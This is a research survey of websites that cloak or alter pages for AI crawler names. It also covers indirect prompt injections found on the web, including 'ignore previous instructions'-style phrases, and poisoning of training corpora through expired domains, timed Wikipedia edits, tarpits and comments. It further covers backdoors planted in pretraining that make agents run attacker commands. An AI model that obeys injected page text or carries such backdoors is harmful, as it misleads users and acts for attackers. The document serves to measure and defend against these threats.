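The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular domains on Tranco, a ranking widely used in web research. Only 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. Many of the others exist only to redirect visitors or serve other software, and some refused Chrome. The researchers then merged related domains, such as the 137 country versions of one search engine, and dropped sites where a Chrome request failed. This left 4,705 sites. On each, they requested the homepage and up to two internal pages.

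The study counted a refusal when an identity received an error, a block page, a CAPTCHA or similar challenge, or no response within 25 seconds, while every Chrome request for the same page succeeded. Sites that refuse Chrome therefore do not appear in the results, so the refusal rates are probably too low.

### Telling alteration from page churn

Altered pages are harder to count than refusals because a page's advertisements, headlines and timestamps can change between two visits by the same browser. When Chen and colleagues counted any difference in the text, they flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites for AI crawler names, but they also flagged 7.2% of sites when they compared two Chrome copies. An audit without the Chrome comparison would have counted ordinary page changes as cloaking.

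PARALLAX measures the churn on each page and subtracts it. The program requests the page as Chrome, then under the 15 other identities in random order, then as Chrome again. It makes a third Chrome request at a random point in between. The sequence takes a minute or two.

To compare two copies, the method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words. It divides the number of runs that appear in both copies by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives a distance, δ, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no run in common. If r₁ and r₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and p is the copy sent to a crawler's name, the displacement Δ is:

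Δ = min[δ(r₁, p), δ(r₂, p)] − δ(r₁, r₂)

The first term is the distance between the crawler's copy and the closer Chrome copy. The second term is the distance between the two Chrome copies, which measures churn. Suppose GPTBot's copy of a page is 0.31 from the first Chrome copy and 0.28 from the last, while the Chrome copies are 0.04 from each other. The displacement is 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24, so churn explains little of the difference.

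A short addition to a long page barely changes this number, so the researchers also counted the words in sentences that appeared in neither Chrome copy, again correcting for churn. This measure, which they called excess, includes hidden text, such as comments in a page's code and words styled to be invisible to people.

The researchers used the third Chrome request to set the thresholds. It gives the same name as the other Chrome requests, so any difference between its copy of the page and theirs should come from churn. They used half of the sites to choose thresholds that would flag this request on at most 1% of sites. When they tested the thresholds on the other half, the method flagged 0.9%.

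The researchers also tested PARALLAX by planting alterations on their own server. They built 1,480 test pages from 40 articles and removed, replaced or added text only for requests that used an AI crawler's name. PARALLAX found 97% of the alterations and flagged none of the unaltered pages. When the researchers compared each page with only one copy fetched as Chrome, and raised the thresholds to limit false alarms, it found 77%.

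The 97% figure overstates how well the method detects an omission like the kettle shop's. The method did worst on short omissions, finding only 42% of them when the researchers removed about a tenth of the text. If the kettle page has 1,000 words and the recall notice has 30, removing the notice gives a distance of about 0.04, and the method flags a displacement only above 0.05. The method would be more likely to catch the invented safety rating, because on a page that otherwise changes little it flags more than about eight words of new text.

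### Refusals by name

The table gives the main results for nine of the identities, measured from a university network.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unfamiliar research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
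| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

The refusals were stable. When the researchers repeated the flagged requests four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

Sites were reacting to particular names, since few of them refused Firefox or the unfamiliar bot. They were not singling out AI, since they refused the imitation Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, and 23.1% of them refused python-requests, a common tool for downloading pages. Sites seem to refuse names that they or their CDNs recognize as automated.

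Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals, and they appear to apply different rules. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unfamiliar bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which looks like general bot management. Of those behind Cloudflare, 0.9% refused the unfamiliar bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which requires a rule that targets AI bots by name.

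About a third of all the sites, 1,522, refused at least one AI name. Nearly half of these (726) refused all eight. Another 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers. Many sites that refuse AI crawlers therefore don't distinguish between training and other uses.

The gap between refusals of training crawlers and of on-demand fetchers is wider on less popular sites. Chen and colleagues also tested 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and 1 million, of which 19.7% to 22.1% refused the training crawlers and only 7.8% to 10.9% refused the on-demand fetchers. Among the sites behind Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User. A default setting could explain this difference, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025. If so, many owners of smaller sites may never have decided to refuse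 GPTBot.

The rates also depend on where the request comes from and which page it is for. Between 13.4% and 22.7% of sites refused the AI names from a home connection, and between 6.6% and 16.4% did from a data center in Australia. Those tests covered only homepages, which may partly explain the lower figures. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Landing Page* that sites refused a standard automated browser more often on later pages than on the first. A survey limited to homepages could therefore understate how often a crawler is refused across a whole site.

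### Imitations and real crawlers

All these figures describe a program that claims a crawler's name without proof. Anthropic's real fetcher obtained 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the imitation, and sites blocked it on 2%. If the same held for every site that refused the name Claude-User, sites would block the real fetcher on about 0.4% of the sample, compared with 17.7% for the imitation. This is a rough estimate from 180 pages. About 7% of the requests for those pages ended in errors, and counting all of them as blocks would raise the estimate to about 1.6%.

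There is no comparable test of a real training crawler. The difference between how sites treat the imitation and the real crawler is probably smaller for GPTBot than for Claude-User, because an owner who objects to AI training wants to refuse the real GPTBot too. The high rate for CCBot is also hard to interpret, because sites can check CCBot's address and Common Crawl may therefore get many pages that the imitation did not.

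A crawler that cannot prove its identity can regain much of its access by posing as a browser. When the download program claimed to be Chrome instead of an AI crawler, 61% of the refusals disappeared on the university network and 69% on the home connection. The rest remained, presumably because those sites also blocked the software itself. Proving its identity helped Anthropic's fetcher at least as much as posing as Chrome helped the download program, although the two tests used different samples. Refusals are therefore a weak reason for a well-known company to crawl anonymously when it wants pages for its assistant, but a stronger reason for a small operator that no CDN recognizes.

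### What sites declare in robots.txt

Most surveys of AI crawler access check robots.txt files instead of requesting pages under different names. This takes less work, and it can show past restrictions because archives keep old copies of the files. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) used the Wayback Machine, a web archive, to collect earlier versions of robots.txt and terms of service for the sites behind major training corpora. It measured the share of each corpus's text that came from domains fully closed to at least one AI developer or archive. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of consent file, such restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains.

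A site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether it will refuse an on-demand fetcher. In the PARALLAX study, 88% of the refusals of these fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid the fetcher, while 62% of the sites that did forbid it still sent it the page.

Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in October 2024. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser, first identifying it as ordinary Chrome and then as ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, another name associated with Anthropic. At least 1,433 sites, or 14%, refused the browser under both Anthropic names, and only 35 of those sites named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

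The older figure may better reflect how sites treat real crawlers. Liu and colleagues chose these names because Anthropic did not publish its crawlers' addresses at the time. Sites had no official list to check, so those that refused the imitation ClaudeBot would probably have refused the real one too. Anthropic now publishes a list, and some of the 27.8% of sites that refused ClaudeBot in 2026 may have been rejecting an impostor. The two studies also counted refusals differently, so the rise from 14% to 27.8% does not measure growth in opposition to AI training.

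Refusal varies widely with the kind of site. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on October 7, 2026. Only 3.2% blocked an AI training crawler, and 0.5% blocked an AI search crawler. A startup usually wants people to find it, whereas a newspaper may want to sell its archive.

This difference could affect the quality of a corpus. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. A training crawler that obeys robots.txt would therefore miss far more reputable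 news than misinformation.

The gap nearly vanished when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested the homepages as ClaudeBot, which 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the others refused. When they used the name anthropic-ai, 18.0% of the reputable sites refused, compared with 10.2% of the others. The two groups thus differ mainly in their robots.txt rules, and a crawler that ignored those rules would encounter less of the imbalance.

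These results do not show that language models learn from more misinformation than before. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could not see which sites any company trained its models on, and data curation or licensing deals could change the balance. The ratings also cover mostly English-language sources and depend on human judgment.

### Altered pages

Sites altered pages far less often than they refused crawlers. The share was 3.2% to 4.6% for AI names and 2.9% for the unfamiliar bot, so only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points seem specific to AI names. Many sites send a shorter or different page to anything that does not call itself a browser. Intumwayase and colleagues found in *UA-Radar* (2023) that browser names make little difference, and the low rate for Firefox in the PARALLAX study is consistent with this.

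Much of the remainder also has an innocent explanation. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of sites sent AI crawlers a ready-made version of a page that relied on scripts in Chrome, compared with 0.1% for the unfamiliar bot. Sites have long prepared such versions for search engines, which may be why requests using Googlebot's name received more altered pages than those using any AI crawler's name.

Altered pages were more common on commercial sites. Requests under AI names received them on 8.4% of travel sites and 7.5% of online shops, compared with 0.9% of government sites. An altered page at the kettle shop would therefore stand out less than on most other kinds of site. However, these figures include harmless differences, and the travel category contained only 83 sites.

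The researchers used a language model to look for text written for AI systems among the passages sent only to requests under AI names. It marked passages on 177 sites, but most were block notices and sign-in prompts that it had misread. The researchers then reviewed these and other passages that mentioned AI by hand, and found four sites, about one in 1,200, with text that addressed AI systems and was never sent to browsers. Two provided documentation for coding agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and one was the news publisher with the sponsored copy, evidently TIME.

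None of the four resembles the kettle shop, but the review was not designed to find such a page. The researchers looked for advertising, instructions and text written for AI systems, and did not check whether ordinary sentences were true. If a shop added a false safety rating in the style of its other product descriptions, the language model could have classed the change as harmless variation. The site would then be counted among the few percent with altered pages without anyone having read the false sentence. The study therefore counts the sites that openly address AI systems, but sets only a loose limit on how many mislead them.

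### Text addressed to AI in plain view

Some sites put messages for AI systems in pages that every visitor receives. Security researchers call such a message an indirect prompt injection if it instructs a model to do something its user did not request. Researchers can find these messages by scanning a web archive, without comparing the pages served to different visitors.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and excluded tutorials and news articles that only quoted them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. These pages came from only 285 hosts.

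The researchers found more examples through two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt the model, for instance by getting it to return random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted work, and about 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. A person viewing the page would not have seen 87% of them. Many were in the headers sent with a page, which a pipeline that extracts only the page's text would drop.

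Most of these injections do not work. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of them, and the models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text and about 1% or less with other formats. Small models followed them most often, in 8% of plain-text trials.

Google reached a similar view of their quality in April 2026. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to judge what each suspicious passage was for, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts at promotion, efforts to keep AI systems away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like the work of individuals experimenting, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have started from a very small number.

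Some sites address AI systems through llms.txt, a proposed public file that summarizes a site for language models and lists its most useful pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A search for known phrases found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files and promotional instructions in 102. Only four files contained genuine prompt injections.

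Chen and colleagues found stronger steering among popular sites, perhaps because the researchers used a language model to sort the text. About 70 sites used llms.txt to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. Such directives can change an assistant's answer. Three more sites put directives in the Markdown versions of their pages. One of these sites belonged to a company that listed the categories in which AI assistants should not place it.

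The archive scans would miss a message shown only to GPTBot, because Common Crawl contains only what sites sent to CCBot, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and colleagues compared what different visitors received, and nearly all the sites where they detected typical wording also showed it to browsers. This suggests that scanning one copy of each page would catch most such text, at least where sites do not check the crawler's address.

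### Alterations that outsiders would miss

PARALLAX compares text, so it cannot detect a swapped photograph or a link with the same text but a new destination. It can also miss a changed number. Replacing one price in a 1,000-word page gives a distance of about 0.01, well below the threshold, even though the price may be the only thing on the page that a shopper asks an assistant about.

A site could also alter only a few chosen pages. Suppose the kettle shop has 1,000 product pages, all linked from its homepage, and changes only the one with the recall notice. PARALLAX samples at most two internal pages, so it would have no more than a 0.2% chance of requesting the altered one. Even if many shops did this, a survey of 4,705 sites would probably find only a handful. The survey can show that sites do not alter pages wholesale for AI names, but it provides little evidence about rare, targeted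 attacks.

The largest remaining gap is that Chen and colleagues' requests could not reach the pages that sites reserve for verified crawlers. The rate of such cloaking could be close to zero or much higher than the rate they measured, and no outside survey of this kind can determine which. OpenAI or Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the same comparison from their own addresses. The researchers' main sweep took about two hours on one 16-core machine.

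## Whether poisoned pages reach training corpora and change models

Outside researchers cannot retrieve the pages that sites reserve for verified crawlers, but they can look for false content in the resulting training data and models. A tailored page affects training only if a crawler stores it, a curation pipeline keeps it, and the model learns something from it. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though usually separately and with content that any visitor could have read.

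### Bought domains and well-timed edits

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two attacks that put false content into a dataset without the attacker having to recognize a crawler. In one, split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired domains that image datasets still list and replaces the images. The researchers looked up the prices of these domains and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

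The image dataset COYO-700M was already open to poisoning on the day it was released. Collecting its image addresses had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired by then. An attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Poisoning a much smaller share of a dataset can also do damage. The team trained an image-recognition model on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted the model to mislabel, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave six of the ten targeted pictures the wrong label the team had chosen. In a parallel test, a filter for unsafe images rejected about nine of ten harmless pictures.

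In frontrunning poisoning, Carlini and colleagues' attack on Wikipedia's snapshots, an attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot copies it, so that volunteers have little time to revert the edit. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would copy an article. They also found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

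The team made no edits to test this, and their estimate ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone who tried to edit so many articles. So although 6.5% of articles are exposed to the attack, one attacker could not poison them all.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used split-view poisoning by looking for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. In the dataset CC-3M, only one domain fit, and its new owner, a domain-name speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no such domain in LAION-400M, but their copies dated from 2021 and 2022, so the search could not have detected later attacks. Six datasets have since published hashes, which let downloaders detect changed images.

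### What recognition changes

A split-view attacker has to buy a domain because the listed address belongs, or used to belong, to someone else. Frontrunning requires predicting when the snapshot will be taken, because volunteers will soon correct the article. The kettle shop has to do neither, because it already owns its address and can choose what to send when GPTBot's request arrives. The false page needs to appear only in that response, so no customer or moderator can correct it. The shop can repeat this at every later crawl at no extra cost.

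Carlini and colleagues say this is possible because people who download a dataset assume that every website sends the same content to everyone who requests a given address.

However, recognizing a crawler lets the shop control only its own pages. Someone buying domains can choose the ones that host the most images in a dataset, and a vandal on Wikipedia benefits from the encyclopedia's reputation. The shop has one domain that few other sites link to, and Common Crawl may collect only a handful of its pages.

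A site can partly make up for this by generating more pages. Zhang and colleagues ran the tarpit Iocaine on their own machine and sent a crawler into it. On an ordinary site with similar pages, the crawler ran out of links after 395 requests. Iocaine supplied more than four new addresses for every page fetched, and 5,053 had not been fetched when the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests. The number of false pages one site can supply therefore depends mostly on the limits the crawler's operator sets.

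### Tool output in Common Crawl

AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store, but Common Crawl does. Zhang and colleagues searched its archives for pages generated by the anti-AI tools that people discuss on Reddit. They used posts and comments to identify eight public addresses where such tools were running. They then downloaded every archived page from those addresses and checked each one for the tools' output.

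Three of the eight had supplied generated pages to Common Crawl between January and June 2026. The archives held 564 distinct generated documents: 495 from the maze built by the tarpit Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain's feed.

None of these captures shows that a site recognized CCBot. All three addresses belonged to the tools' developers. Poison Fountain's feed sends corrupted text to anyone who requests it, and the Nepenthes maze was open to every crawler. A better test would be an ordinary website that sends crawlers to Poison Fountain and serves its readers the normal pages. Zhang and colleagues found one independent deployment of Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it.

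The Iocaine developer's own sites come closer to such a case. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct generated documents from two of them, a documentation site and a code-hosting site. Both presumably have human readers, and Iocaine sends generated pages only to requests that match its rules for crawlers, so the server most likely recognized CCBot, perhaps just by its declared name. But Zhang and colleagues do not say what a browser received at the same addresses, and they left these sites out of their main count because no Reddit post had disclosed them.

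The 4,917 documents would make up only about one page in 450,000 even if they all came from a single monthly archive of 2.2 billion pages. The search could have missed many poisoned pages, though. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so researchers cannot search for known passages, and their list would not have included sites that used the feed without telling anyone.

### What the filters keep

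Zhang and colleagues next tested whether curation would remove the tools' output. They reproduced the pipelines behind three public text corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, all built from Common Crawl. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (two versions) | 5.6% and 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
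| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary crawled pages, partly because they select English text and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Technical documentation is a more revealing comparison because much of Poison Fountain's output imitates it. FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of the imitation documentation but more than 99% of the real documentation, so it was not filtering out the poisoned text because of its errors.

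DCLM-baseline looks safer because it discards nearly everything, including almost all the text that FineWeb had already accepted. Its pipeline includes a classifier that scores page quality. Used alone, this classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

Poison Fountain's code passed filtering at an even higher rate. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub and 95.3% of code from an existing training corpus. Filtering hardly changed the share of hand-checked Poison Fountain samples with defects, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% after.

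This result shows what would happen if someone uploaded Poison Fountain's code to GitHub. It does not carry over directly to tailored web pages, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not crawled sites. Code that a website sends to GPTBot would go through whatever pipeline OpenAI uses, and Zhang and colleagues could test only public pipelines.

The researchers also ran the pipelines on the pages that Common Crawl had stored. Between 3.0% and 6.1% of the Nepenthes pages survived, close to the rates for the text the researchers had generated themselves. Of the pages from the blogger's homemade tarpit, 69.1% survived under FineWeb and 63.6% under C4. Their text was nonsense, so developers cannot assume that their filters will remove a tarpit's output.

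Poison known to work also survives. The researchers paired examples from three published poisoning attacks with their clean originals, and the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

### One page in FineWeb

In addition to using a reproduced pipeline, Zhang and colleagues searched a real corpus, FineWeb. Its released version covers Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025, so it could not be used to check for Poison Fountain or the blogger's tarpit. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in that period. The researchers scanned the parts of FineWeb built from two archives that together held 36 of those captures, and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents.

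The page's capture time matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from. It contains word sequences such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas," and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page of this kind will not noticeably affect a model, but finding it confirms that a page from an anti-AI tool can pass from a web server into a released training corpus, at roughly the rate the reproduced pipeline predicts.

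### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker who has no website can write on someone else's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections as a way into training data. Every visitor can see a comment, so the attacker does not need to recognize a crawler. The researchers estimated how often an attempt to place a comment on a random web page would end with the comment in a training corpus:

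P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extracted text contains the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

They got the first number from a sample of 181,857 pages in a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, 3.4% of which had comments. For the other two, they replaced real comments in archived pages with false ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the public tools behind Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The extracted text contained the false comment 71.9% of the time.

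The filters then removed all but 5.5% of these pages. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8%, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and quality filters kept 47.1% of what remained. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so whether a page was removed depended mostly on the rest of its content.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But the 0.13% estimate is probably too high, because a page with a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In their breakdown of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the rate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further.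 The researchers could not measure that effect because they posted only on their own test sites to avoid harming anyone.

Other content from outsiders does not reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl's pages. A browser usually loads an ad by running a script after the page arrives, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The crawler can collect TIME's ads for AI systems because the publisher's server includes them in the text of the page.

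A site that alters its own pages is more likely to get false text into a training corpus than someone who comments on other sites. The kettle shop doesn't need anyone's permission to post, and it can put its false safety rating in the main text, which extraction tools try to preserve. The altered page must still pass the filters, but they would probably treat it much as they treat the original. However, a commenter can spread a claim across thousands of unrelated sites, which the shop cannot do.

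### How many documents a backdoor needs

The amount of poison needed to change a model depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues on a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

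Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

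The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. The team planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second backdoor's success.

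The studies of Common Crawl examine whether poisoned pages can reach training data. Souly and colleagues skipped that step by putting all 250 poisoned documents straight into the data. They also measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, before post-training, the stage in which a company trains a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools before releasing it. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a realistic version of post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

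Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address that gap in an October follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

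The backdoor survived in tests of two triggers, in which each agent had 32 attempts at every prompt. With the more effective trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, the largest agent did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

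However, 0.1% of this corpus was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiments, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document result therefore does not extend to every backdoor. A backdoor that causes a harmful action and has to survive post-training seems to need many more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish and is tested before post-training.

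It is uncertain how this applies to the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues tested the small dose with only one trigger and in one training run, so the more effective trigger might have worked better. The backdoor also grew stronger with model size, and commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. But companies do more extensive post-training than the researchers did, which might remove more of the backdoor.

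### Changing what a model believes

The kettle shop wants a model to tell everyone that its kettle is the safest on the market, not only users whose prompts contain a backdoor's trigger. Such a claim may have to compete with other text about kettles in the corpus, whereas clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

Graf and colleagues tested this kind of influence by training models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A neutral model would do so about 50% of the time.

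The comments had a clear effect right after pretraining. The largest model scored 52.5% without poison, 63.7% when 0.001% of its training text was poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% was. Lower poisoning rates are more realistic because a comment is usually only a small part of its page.

Training the models on clean examples of following instructions removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model's score fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart. The test used 20 pairs of statements for each of three rivalries, so a remaining difference of two or three points could be chance. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, and the largest only 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which persisted better in larger models.

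Fine-tuning experiments suggest that instilling a firmer belief takes many documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on generated documents that treated false facts as true. The models typically began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training a model with 8 billion parameters on 40 false facts. The model showed belief in 8% of cases with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

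The two experiments measured belief differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Neither involved pretraining, which mixes false documents with billions of others and is followed by post-training. Still, the results suggest that one altered page is unlikely to change a model's beliefs. The shop would have a better chance if it published hundreds of differently worded pages or if other sites repeated its claim.

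Leaving out the recall notice works differently because it only withholds information from the model. If a safety agency and several newspapers reported the recall, the model could still learn of it from their reports. The omission would matter most for an obscure product whose maker is the only source of information about it.

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed backdoors more effectively than false claims. It removed nearly all the gibberish from poisoned pages in one attack and most of the triggers in another, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. The rewriting is meant to fix clumsy prose, so it won't necessarily remove a false sentence that is already fluent.

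### Making a model worse in general

Poison Fountain's developers want to damage AI systems as a whole, which requires neither a trigger nor a particular false belief. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this kind of damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and tested both on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. If ε is the share of poisoned text, the relative damage Δ is:

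Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1

The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as poison gets rarer. Standard theory suggests that a should be 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. This is because a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of its loss, where small moves barely change its performance, so the damage grows only with the square of that distance.

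This account cannot explain why the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show that fractional exponents can arise when much of what a model has to learn comes from rare, extreme examples. In their simplified mathematical model, q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is 2 − 2/q if training data is plentiful, and q/(q + 2) if the amount of data grows only as fast as the complexity of the problem. With q = 4, the exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67. Cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a thirtieth in the first case, but only to about a fifth in the second.

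If real language models behave like the second case, rare poison does more general harm than the standard theory predicts. The link between the researchers' simplified model and real training is a hypothesis. The researchers also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so their curve may not hold for very small amounts.

For this kind of harm, the poisoned share of the corpus matters as well as the number of documents. Zhang and colleagues' main count found 564 documents, more than the 250 that created a backdoor, but these were unrelated nonsense and errors that did not teach a common response to a trigger. Only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain's feed, and the archives hold billions of pages. Unless many more sites are sending its output to crawlers unnoticed, the project is far from measurably affecting models trained on Common Crawl.

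## What tailored pages do to assistants that read the live web

An assistant that reads the live web may look at only a few pages before it answers, so a single false page can determine the answer. In a pretraining corpus, that page would be one among billions of documents. If the kettle shop hides the recall notice from ChatGPT-User in the morning, ChatGPT could tell someone that afternoon that the kettle has no known faults.

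### From the page to the answer

When a customer asks an assistant whether a shop's kettle is safe, the shop's page reaches the assistant without going through the curation applied to training data. The assistant still has to choose the page from its search results, unless the customer supplies the address. Even if the page ranks highly, the shop may send the assistant's fetcher different text from what its customers see.

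| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| False pages needed | Hundreds or thousands in most experiments | One can be enough |
| Screening | Bulk filters and deduplication | Choice of search results |
| Delay before users see the effect | Months | Seconds |
| People affected | Potentially anyone who uses the model | Those whose questions lead to the page |
| Remedy | More training, or a new model | Correcting or dropping the page |

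Other sources, such as a safety agency's warning, can make up for the missing notice only if they are among the few pages the assistant retrieves into its context.

Once the shop restores the notice, or the assistant's operator stops using the shop's pages, the assistant stops basing new answers on the false copy. But nobody corrects the old answers, so a customer who bought the kettle last week may go on using it. Restoring the page also removes the evidence, unless the operator kept the text that its fetcher received.

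### SPLX's test pages

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes two tests of whether AI tools would repeat the content of pages tailored to them. SPLX built websites that checked the User-Agent string for the names of AI clients and sent those clients a different page. The clients included ChatGPT, Perplexity and Atlas, an OpenAI browser in which ChatGPT can open pages for its user. The Hacker News names the researchers as Ivan Vlahov and Bastien Eymery.

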